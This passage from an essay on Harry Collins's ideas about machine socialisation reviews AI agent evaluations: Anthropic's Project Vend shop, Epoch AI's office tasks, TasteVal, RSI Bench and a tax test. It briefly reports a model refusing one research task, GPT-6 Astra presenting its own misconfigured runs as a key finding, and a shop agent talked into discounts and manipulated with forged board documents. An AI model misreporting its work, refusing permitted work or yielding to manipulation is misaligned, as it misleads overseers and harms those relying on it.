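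This is a good account of how a group can keep learning, but it leaves open whether the machine joins a group of people or of other machines. Machines that learned mainly from one another would be moving toward Collins's Level V or VI, a society of their own, and might not know how to behave at a cricket club. The social path leads to Level III only if people make up much of the group.

### Claude runs a shop

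Anthropic's Project Vend gave a model a role in which people relied on it for snacks. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices, wrote to suppliers, dealt with customers on the office chat system and kept notes. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, did the physical work.

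The shop lost roughly a fifth of its starting money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into discounts. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop, but even though it had a memory, it was offering discounts again within days.

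In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models and better software for tracking stock and customers largely ended the loss-making weeks. Anthropic partly credited routine procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. It also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive, but this agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Another version ran a machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. Reporters there used forged board documents and a lot of persuasion to get nearly everything free, and the machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

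These models are now old, and a newsroom where people try to trick the shopkeeper is not a typical market. But the shop tested how the models dealt with customers who wanted different things than the owner did and repeatedly said so, which ordinary benchmarks leave out.

### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has since tried newer models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standard it uses for employees. The first full round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count this as failure, because a person would still have to find and fix every mistake.

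In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported an average of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

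The "none on any task" result sounds worse than it is. Before the October report, Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If testers drop the tasks that models pass, only tasks that models fail will remain. If the two rounds are comparable, the rise from 65% to 82% between two versions of Fable also suggests that the remaining failures may not last long.

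Doing tasks well is also different from having a job. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He explicitly leaves out dealing with other people and most actual jobs, which Collins would say are the interesting part.

### Choosing experiments

Models do much better where results come back quickly and performance is scored numerically. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments in AI research. The model described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carried it out and reported the results. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each of the eight tasks, and models were compared with the best human attempt.

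The comparison uses the time that experiments ran on one Nvidia H100, a chip for AI computing:

compute multiplier = expert's chip time / model's chip time to reach the same score

If the expert needed 20 hours to reach a score and the model needed 10, the multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. That average covers only seven tasks, because Opus refused the eighth, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.15 and 4.37. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, ignoring chip time, have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

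This is a real achievement in work that usually takes years of training, but the coding agent belonged to the same family of models as Opus 5.5, which might have made their exchanges smoother. Jaffe and Sherburn also deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and results that were easy to check, and no task required persuading a colleague that the problem was worth solving.

### Correction by peers

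In science, colleagues do much of the correcting. Collins and Thorne describe how researchers who disagree usually see where consensus is forming and join it, while a stubborn few may end up on the fringe. In either case, their colleagues' reaction has consequences for them.

In the closest machine test, research agents worked on a question from an unpublished paper, and its authors graded the results as conference reviewers would. According to R&D World, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and had six days, web access and a $3,000 budget for model use. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents' AI-written reviews had already raised many of the problems the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction. They left more than half of the budget unspent.

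The human reviewers graded only the finished work, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents would have responded if a colleague had told them on the second day to start again. It does show that noticing a fault wasn't enough to make them change course. Claudius had nearly the opposite problem, since it gave in to almost anyone. A good member of a group has to take some criticism seriously and ignore the rest, which is domain discrimination applied to one's own work.

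Correction also spreads differently among machines. When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction normally stays in that conversation or that user's notes. A company may later train on many users' feedback, but then the model learns a blend of what thousands of people wanted. No single group of colleagues gets the newcomer it trained. (An office that keeps shared notes for its own agent comes closer.)

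### Whether the failures are social

Several of these failures have simpler explanations than a lack of social life. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. This was careless, although Collins might add that students learn to take such care from their supervisors.

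Models also fall far short of the best possible score on tasks where social context hardly matters. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested models on 45 AI research tasks with hidden tests. They scored each model by how much of the gap it closed between a working baseline and the best possible score. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% on average, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. Because the tests are numerical, the lack of a childhood is unlikely to explain these low scores. The results don't compare models with human researchers, since the best possible score can be perfection, which people might not reach either.

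Other failures look more social. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still crammed its chart with information, while a human designer made a simple one. The designer presumably had a better idea of what readers would bother to look at.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, offers a clearer case. In one example, a homeowner named Anna had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To get a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, she had to have lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that both dates qualified, but didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale was delayed past about August 2027. An accountant who knows how often house sales fall through would probably have warned her. Still, this is one anecdote from a company that sells training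 data and tests.

Claudius is harder to classify. Shopkeepers learn early that customers invent excuses for discounts, but Claude would surely have said, if asked, that a shop shouldn't give away its stock because of a customer's memo. As in the example of the goats after the apocalypse, the model probably had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it. Anthropic suggested another cause, that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to please.

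Researchers could tell these explanations apart by supplying the missing context and repeating the task, much as Epoch AI did when it gave its board-game players a strategy guide. For example, a colleague might write a page about who reads Epoch AI's charts and what those readers tend to skip. If Fable then made a clean chart, it had lacked knowledge that it could have picked up during a few months in the office. If the chart was still cluttered, more time among colleagues might not help unless the model also got better at using what they told it.

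### The Surrender

The subtitle of Collins's 2018 book, "Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers", refers to handing over parts of everyday life to machines that only seem competent. Timms recounts that Collins himself had to buy another airline ticket because the airline's computer did not match "Harry Collins" with "Harold Collins". A human at the desk could have repaired the mismatch in a second.

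Timms saw a different danger in the example. The computer was applying rules that people had written, and he thought the real problem was that it let a large organisation ignore a customer without anyone having to face him. Collins's later example, the British Post Office scandal, supports Timms's view. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them on evidence from Horizon, accounting software that reported losses that had never happened. Horizon couldn't hold a conversation, but judges and juries believed the Post Office when it insisted that the software was reliable.

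Collins worries that fluency will make such mistakes harder to resist, and improvement could do the same. People have to check everything if a system gets a third of its work wrong, but if it makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 99% of them right, checking soon feels like a waste of time, and ten people a day get a wrong decision that nobody looks at. The Surrender therefore doesn't depend on machines staying stupid, although the 2018 book tends to suggest it does.

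### Machines that socialise people

Collins's fear that models will end up socialising people goes further than the Surrender. In 2024 he called this "far more terrifying than the singularity", the idea that machines will outgrow human control. He reasoned that slaves know they are slaves and can revolt. But if fluent machines take part in every social group, newcomers will learn partly from the machines, and the groups will become less distinct without anyone noticing.

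Some evidence suggests that people pick up words from chatbots. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development examined about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common in speech after its release in November 2022. Some of the speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had edited. But a 2025 Florida State University study of 22 million words of unscripted talk from science and technology podcasts found a similar rise in such words and no comparable rise in their ordinary synonyms.

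Saying "delve" is harmless, and people have long picked up words from books and television, but influence on their opinions matters more. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. The people who used that assistant leaned towards its side in both their writing and a survey afterwards. The experiment didn't show how long the effect lasted.

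None of these studies tests Collins's main claim, that groups will lose their boundaries. To test it, researchers would need to follow groups such as farmers, physicists and Christians for some years, and see whether heavy users of chatbots in different groups came to talk and judge more alike than light users did. It would help to start soon, because people who pick up habits from chatbots also write the text that later models learn from, which will make it harder to find out how any group would have talked without chatbots.
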